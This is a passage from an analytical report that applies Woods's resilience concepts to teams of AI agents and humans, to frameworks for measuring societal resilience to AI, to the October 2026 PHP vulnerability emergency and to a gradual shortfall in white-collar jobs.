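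2. During a drill, ask who or what is in charge of each task, and then move a task from an agent to a person. The answers should agree, and the person should receive the task in a workable state. Time the handover as well. In the AWS outage, monitoring detected the failing health checks at 6:52 in the morning, and engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36.
3. Find out whether people can see what the agents will do next. Woods proposes a "What's Next" diagram for this, but concedes that only custom-made examples exist and no tools that work at scale. A cheap substitute is to pause a drill, have people write down each agent's next action, and compare the answers with what happens.
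4. Check how much capacity for manoeuvre was left when the team called for help, since briefing the helpers uses some of it. Starting more agents is quick, but it adds to the work of the people who review them, so measure their margin separately.
5. Disrupt the team in the middle of its work, and see whether it coordinates and then resumes while some effects of the disruption linger. Include cases where the AI does well, poorly and very badly, and report each separately. The nursing experiment did this for the quality of the advice, but it did not interrupt work in progress.

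These checks mainly test graceful extensibility, and only for the team as it is now. To support a claim of sustained adaptability, they would have to be repeated after major changes, such as a switch to a new model whose behavior nobody has learned to predict.

### Whether progress in AI makes the argument obsolete

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Brittleness may therefore be a fault of older machines, and people may not remain the ones who adapt.

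Woods has heard versions of the promise "A little more technology will be enough, this time" for most of his career. He quoted it in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015) and dated it to 1984. He replies that every system has finite resources and the world keeps changing, partly because other people adapt to whatever the new system can do. As he put it on Profound, progress "moves the limits around", but it does not remove them. In his 2018 chapter, he also argues that leaders use improvements to demand more work, done faster and in more complicated ways, which pushes the improved system back towards its boundary.

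The reply establishes that every system has a boundary, but not where it lies. An agent might work for years without reaching its boundary if its job demands far less than it can handle. The point about leaders would make that less likely, but it is based on past cases, and in some jobs demands may grow more slowly than abilities.

The reply also doesn't show that a human must do the stretching. The units in Woods's theory need not be people, so an AI agent could be one. In 2018 he called catching such problems "a fundamentally human capability". But in the 2021 lecture he described people as the source of extensibility in the systems seen so far, and said that the science offers ways to build it into systems with autonomous capabilities. His cases support that description of existing systems much better than they support the claim that only people can provide extensibility.

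Even the description may partly reflect how researchers find their cases. AWS says its automation recovers from a wide variety of problems, but a fault that software repairs in a second rarely leads to a public report. Researchers mostly study outages and accidents that automation failed to handle, so people appear as the rescuers in nearly all of them.

Recent AI achievements are weaker evidence against brittleness than they seem. Completing longer tasks shows that an agent's limits have expanded, but not what happens when it exceeds them. Solving an open problem is stronger evidence, because the AI has to find a method that nobody gave it, which is part of extending its capacity. But a theorem doesn't change while the AI is proving it, whereas during an outage or on a hospital ward, the agent would also have to notice that the situation was no longer the one it had prepared for, and get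 help while it still had room to act.

A fair trial would put a team of current agents through the hidden-disturbance test outlined earlier, with people watching and helping only if the agents asked. If the agents passed repeatedly, that would be good evidence that people don't have to be the source of extensibility in that job. A company that removes its people before running such a trial gives up a source of adaptation without knowing whether the agents can replace it.

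## How to check a claim that a society is resilient to AI

When AI harms people outside the team that runs it, the damage depends partly on how hospitals, banks, courts and employers respond, and the team does not control them. Researchers use "societal resilience" to mean a society's capacity to absorb shocks like these, recover and adapt, though their definitions differ. A claim about a whole country is harder to test than one about a robot or a response team, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a whole country and its parts may be resilient in different senses.

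### What the main proposals measure

Much of the current work starts from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues. They trace harm through five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm occurs, and wider impacts follow. Limits on developers act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find, defend against others by training staff to spot the emails, and reduce the damage from a theft by keeping misleading documents among the real ones.

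Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on developers to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, training GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They define resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. They do not propose a way to measure that capacity.

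*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that expose a society to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources for responding to a shock and recovering immediately afterward. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce a risk or prepare for it over the medium to long term.

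They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The results were mixed. Australia was in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, but only 15% of its government entities met the required security practices in 2024. It ranked fifth in the world for healthcare capacity in another index, but had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The researchers did not attempt an overall score because the trial was exploratory. They also had no defined ideal or comparable figures for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's resilience was adequate. They could still identify gaps, such as weak screening of purchases that could help someone make a biological weapon.

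In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reversed the framework to examine how a company that sells AI agents affects everyone else's resilience. They drew up 16 indicators and looked for evidence of each in 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest for resilience measures that fit Microsoft's product strategy, such as verifiable identities for agents and defensive security tools. It was weaker on emergency shutdown, incident disclosure and redress for people whom agents harm.

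The researchers conclude that adaptive capacity dominates Microsoft's profile, but half of their indicators belong to adaptive capacity, so the framework itself partly produces that result. The number of relevant passages is also a poor measure of commitment. Risk thresholds had the most passages, with 25, but if a model reaches the critical level, Microsoft promises only further review and mitigation and does not rule out releasing it. The researchers acknowledge that the documents show only what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does.

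The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by over 100 experts, groups measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to shocks. Its examples for cyberattacks include stronger login checks, isolation of infected systems, offline backups and incident reporting. The report describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects, and they want serious reform of institutions. Because their paper is a research agenda, it does not yet give an assessor anything to measure.

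None of these proposals takes its categories from Woods. Bernardi, Gandhi, Simons and their colleagues do not cite him, and Kapoor and colleagues set out their main theses without mentioning him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two sources for its four functions, a 2017 paper on resilience policy and the infrastructure glossary by Mentges and colleagues.

### How the proposals match Woods's concepts

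The table below is this report's own analysis, since neither Woods nor the proposals make this comparison. It leaves out Simons and colleagues because they reuse the Australian trial's categories, and Kapoor and colleagues because they offer none.

| Category | Closest concept | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues: avoidance and defence | Robustness | Harms that nobody has modelled |
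| Bernardi and colleagues: remedy | Rebound | How far and how fast people recover |
| Bernardi and colleagues: capacity to repeat the cycle | Sustained adaptability | Changing the cycle itself |
| Gandhi and colleagues: vulnerability | None, since it describes exposure | Any response |
| Gandhi and colleagues: coping capacity | Mostly rebound | Actual recovery times |
| Gandhi and colleagues: adaptive capacity | Robustness and sustained adaptability | Evidence from several cycles |
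| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: resist and absorb | Robustness, some graceful degradation | Shocks of an unlisted kind |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: recover | Rebound | Cases with no normal state to restore |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: adapt | Robustness and sustained adaptability | Whether the measures keep changing |

As defined, coping capacity is mostly rebound, but its indicators measure resources for recovery, such as response plans, medical stockpiles and security specialists. None measures how long a country took to restore a service after an earlier attack. One indicator, the share of users who install security fixes, is closer to robustness than to rebound because a fix removes a known vulnerability.

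Adaptive capacity mixes two concepts. Screening orders for synthetic DNA counts as robustness because it protects against a named threat. A steady supply of newly trained security staff could help a country keep adapting, because they can work on threats that nobody has listed yet. A single assessment cannot show whether the country keeps adapting, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding data over time.

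No indicator in the framework measures graceful extensibility. The closest ones count resources a country could use in a surprise, but they include resources already in use. A country with 4.6 hospital beds per 1,000 people, all of them occupied, has less capacity for manoeuvre than one with 2.5 beds per 1,000 and a fifth of them empty. Occupancy would therefore be a better indicator than the number of beds. It would be even better to record how quickly hospitals found extra staff and space in emergencies their plans did not cover.

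The omission is understandable, since it is hard to choose indicators for events nobody can describe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists preparing for "unknown future incidents" as the main challenge for work on incident response and resilience. But an assessor can look for spare capacity without knowing what will use it up. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace workers in critical infrastructure, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene. They also point out that AI needs electricity and telecommunications while helping to run both, so a single failure could disable both the grid and the software that manages it. An assessor could count the staff who can still run a grid without AI and ask when they last did so.

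### Four questions for a government

In his 2018 chapter, Woods names four capabilities that let an organisation adapt continuously. He draws on studies of web companies, which must keep their services running while they grow and change. The questions and signs for governments are an extension of his argument, not part of it.

Initiative is the freedom of people close to a problem to act when the plan does not fit. Too little leaves them waiting for orders, and too much leads them to work at cross-purposes. The threat of punishment for decisions that look wrong in hindsight suppresses initiative. To check for it, a government could ask whether a hospital's IT manager may disconnect a misbehaving AI system at night without permission, and what would happen to her if it were a false alarm. A written rule giving her that authority is some evidence of initiative, but a past false alarm after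 which the manager kept her job is stronger evidence.

Reciprocity means that one unit gives up scarce resources to help another and trusts that the other will return the favour. For example, a tax agency might lend programmers to a health agency in trouble, even if it then missed its own targets. Evidence of reciprocity would be a record of such loans, together with evidence that somebody relaxed the lender's targets. Only loans that no standing agreement required should count, because planned loans are evidence of robustness instead.

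Organisations gain Woods's third capability through direct experience of surprise, which shows them how their people really adapt as difficulties grow. To check a government for this capability, a reader can ask whether its senior officials have been through an emergency exercise without knowing the scenario beforehand. A good sign is an exercise report that records where the plan failed and what people did instead. If every exercise goes to plan, the scenarios are probably too familiar.

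Organisations also need to learn from surprises that people handled well, but most investigate only events that caused or threatened serious loss. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers has a similar emphasis, since signatories commit to reporting serious incidents. A government should ask who investigates the incidents that caused no harm. If officials have changed a procedure because of such an incident, that is a sign that they are learning from them. Public disclosure of incidents and near misses, one of the indicators that Simons and colleagues use, would supply material for these investigations, but they found Microsoft's disclosure "thin and inconsistent".

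Citizens expect government officials, more than web companies, to apply the same rules to everyone, and an official who improvises may treat people arbitrarily. A government could reasonably give a hospital engineer more freedom to depart from the plan than it gives an officer who decides benefit claims.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

This case and the next are also original analysis, applying Woods's concepts to a recent event and then to a made-up one. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers prepared emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in.

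News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. Some operators took their sites offline while they dealt with the flaws, according to *PHP2Shell* (2026) by the security company Malwarebytes.

The fixes are an example of robustness, because software projects expect to find flaws and have procedures for repairing them. But the developers released fixes for only four recent versions of PHP, while the flaws reportedly went back to much older ones, and many servers were running outdated versions. The event was hardly a surprise in Woods's sense for a hosting company with an emergency procedure, but it may well have been one for a volunteer who looks after a club's website.

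Operators who took a site offline on purpose gave up service for a while to avoid a worse loss, which was close to graceful degradation, much like a machine's safe mode. Reopening was rebound, but the time it took is not enough to judge it. Malwarebytes warned that attackers could install a back door, a hidden way to return later, and a site with one could still reopen within an hour and have an excellent recovery curve.

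People also improvised in the hours before the fixes arrived, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected several of their suggestions. The developer Vincent Schmalbach recommended switching off a feature that tracks uploads and blocking the type of request that browsers use to send files. He had checked both changes against PHP's source code, but warned that they were unofficial and would only lower the risk. Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's core developers, had already told someone with a similar idea that updating PHP was the only real protection.

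This was an attempt at graceful extensibility, because people with no formal role in the response offered new defences while there was still time to use them. It is unclear whether the attempt succeeded, because nobody has shown that the changes stopped an attack. Part of the improvised defence also degraded the site, since blocking uploads removed one of its functions.

Arghire reports that attackers became active on a mass scale shortly after the fixes came out. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. A count of attempted break-ins cannot settle this, because it does not show how many succeeded, or how many more would have succeeded if operators had been slower to install the fixes. Comparing break-ins at sites that updated early with those at sites that updated late would help.

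A claim of sustained adaptability would need evidence from later emergencies. The next test may come soon, since *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another serious flaw that was not getting an emergency fix. An assessor could check whether operators respond faster next time and fewer servers still run outdated versions.

### A slow shortfall in white-collar jobs

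Some shocks are gradual. Suppose a country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend would predict, mainly because employers have hired fewer people rather than laid workers off. AI is a possible cause, but a correction after heavy hiring could also explain some of the gap.

A promise that white-collar employment will rebound has to say what level it will return to, and that is hard to choose. If employment has fallen by 700,000 from its peak, one target is the peak, but restoring those jobs would close less than half of the gap between employment and its trend. The other target is the trend, but employment has never been as high as the trend now predicts, so reaching that level would not be a return. If AI is changing which work people need to do, neither target may be worth aiming for.

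Measures designed for sudden job losses can also miss the people affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests unemployment insurance as a way to absorb AI's effects on workers, but in the United States this insurance generally requires recent earnings, so a graduate who never found a first job usually gets nothing. A country could have generous insurance and score well on coping capacity, yet do little for these graduates.

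Graceful extensibility is harder to see here than in the PHP emergency because no single day marks the boundary. An early warning would be a backlog that builds up as each year's graduates take longer than the last to find professional work. Employers and colleges would extend the system's capacity if they opened new routes into work before the backlog became unmanageable, such as paid apprenticeships in fields that had never offered them.

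Sustained adaptability fits this case best. To test it, an assessor would follow several graduating classes and check whether the government replaced programmes that had not worked for earlier ones. Bernardi and colleagues write that a major labour-market disruption could cause instability that is harder to deal with than the first stages of automation, which is a reason to start early.

Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that the case for acting now does not depend on knowing whether AI will destroy jobs, reshape them or create new ones. This is convincing for support that helps people whatever the cause of their trouble, but less so for retraining people to leave occupations that AI is supposed to take over. If their trouble comes from a temporary fall in hiring instead, they may give up a career that would have recovered.

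### Who carries the burden

Simons and colleagues object to the whole approach because talk of resilience can make AI's course seem inevitable and leave everybody else to adjust to it. They note that technology companies have used the word in material that opposes regulation. For example, if graduates respond to the job shortfall by paying for their own retraining, national statistics may show that the workforce adapts well but not that the graduates paid for it.

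Tennison's *AI and Resilience* describes people who live "on the edge", in insecure jobs or on benefits that may stop without warning. In Woods's terms, they have almost no capacity for manoeuvre, so they can barely adjust. Tennison adds that organisations buy AI to become more efficient, which can remove the slack they need to withstand a shock.

The objection has some basis in the definition that Bernardi and colleagues use, which holds fixed what developers build and how far it spreads. But they do this to separate two kinds of measure. They still regard limits on developers as crucial, and they say that successful adaptation should not free companies to make risky deployment decisions. The two kinds of measure can also support each other. For example, a developer that releases a model in stages gives the rest of society more time to prepare.

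Governments can also demand resilience from companies. Simons and colleagues suggest that future rules could make some measures compulsory. The obvious candidates are the measures on which they found Microsoft's commitments weakest, such as emergency shutdown and redress, because companies have the least commercial reason to adopt them voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses legal liability as another way to make developers bear more of the cost of harm.

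These replies show that resilience does not have to shift the burden, but a particular policy still might. A government that pays for media literacy lessons and retraining while requiring nothing of AI companies leaves most of the adjusting to the public. As in the earlier checking steps, an assessor can list who bears the burden of each measure, who benefits and who would suffer if it failed. If the people most exposed to harm also bear most of the burden of protection, the objection holds for that policy, even if the country copes well.
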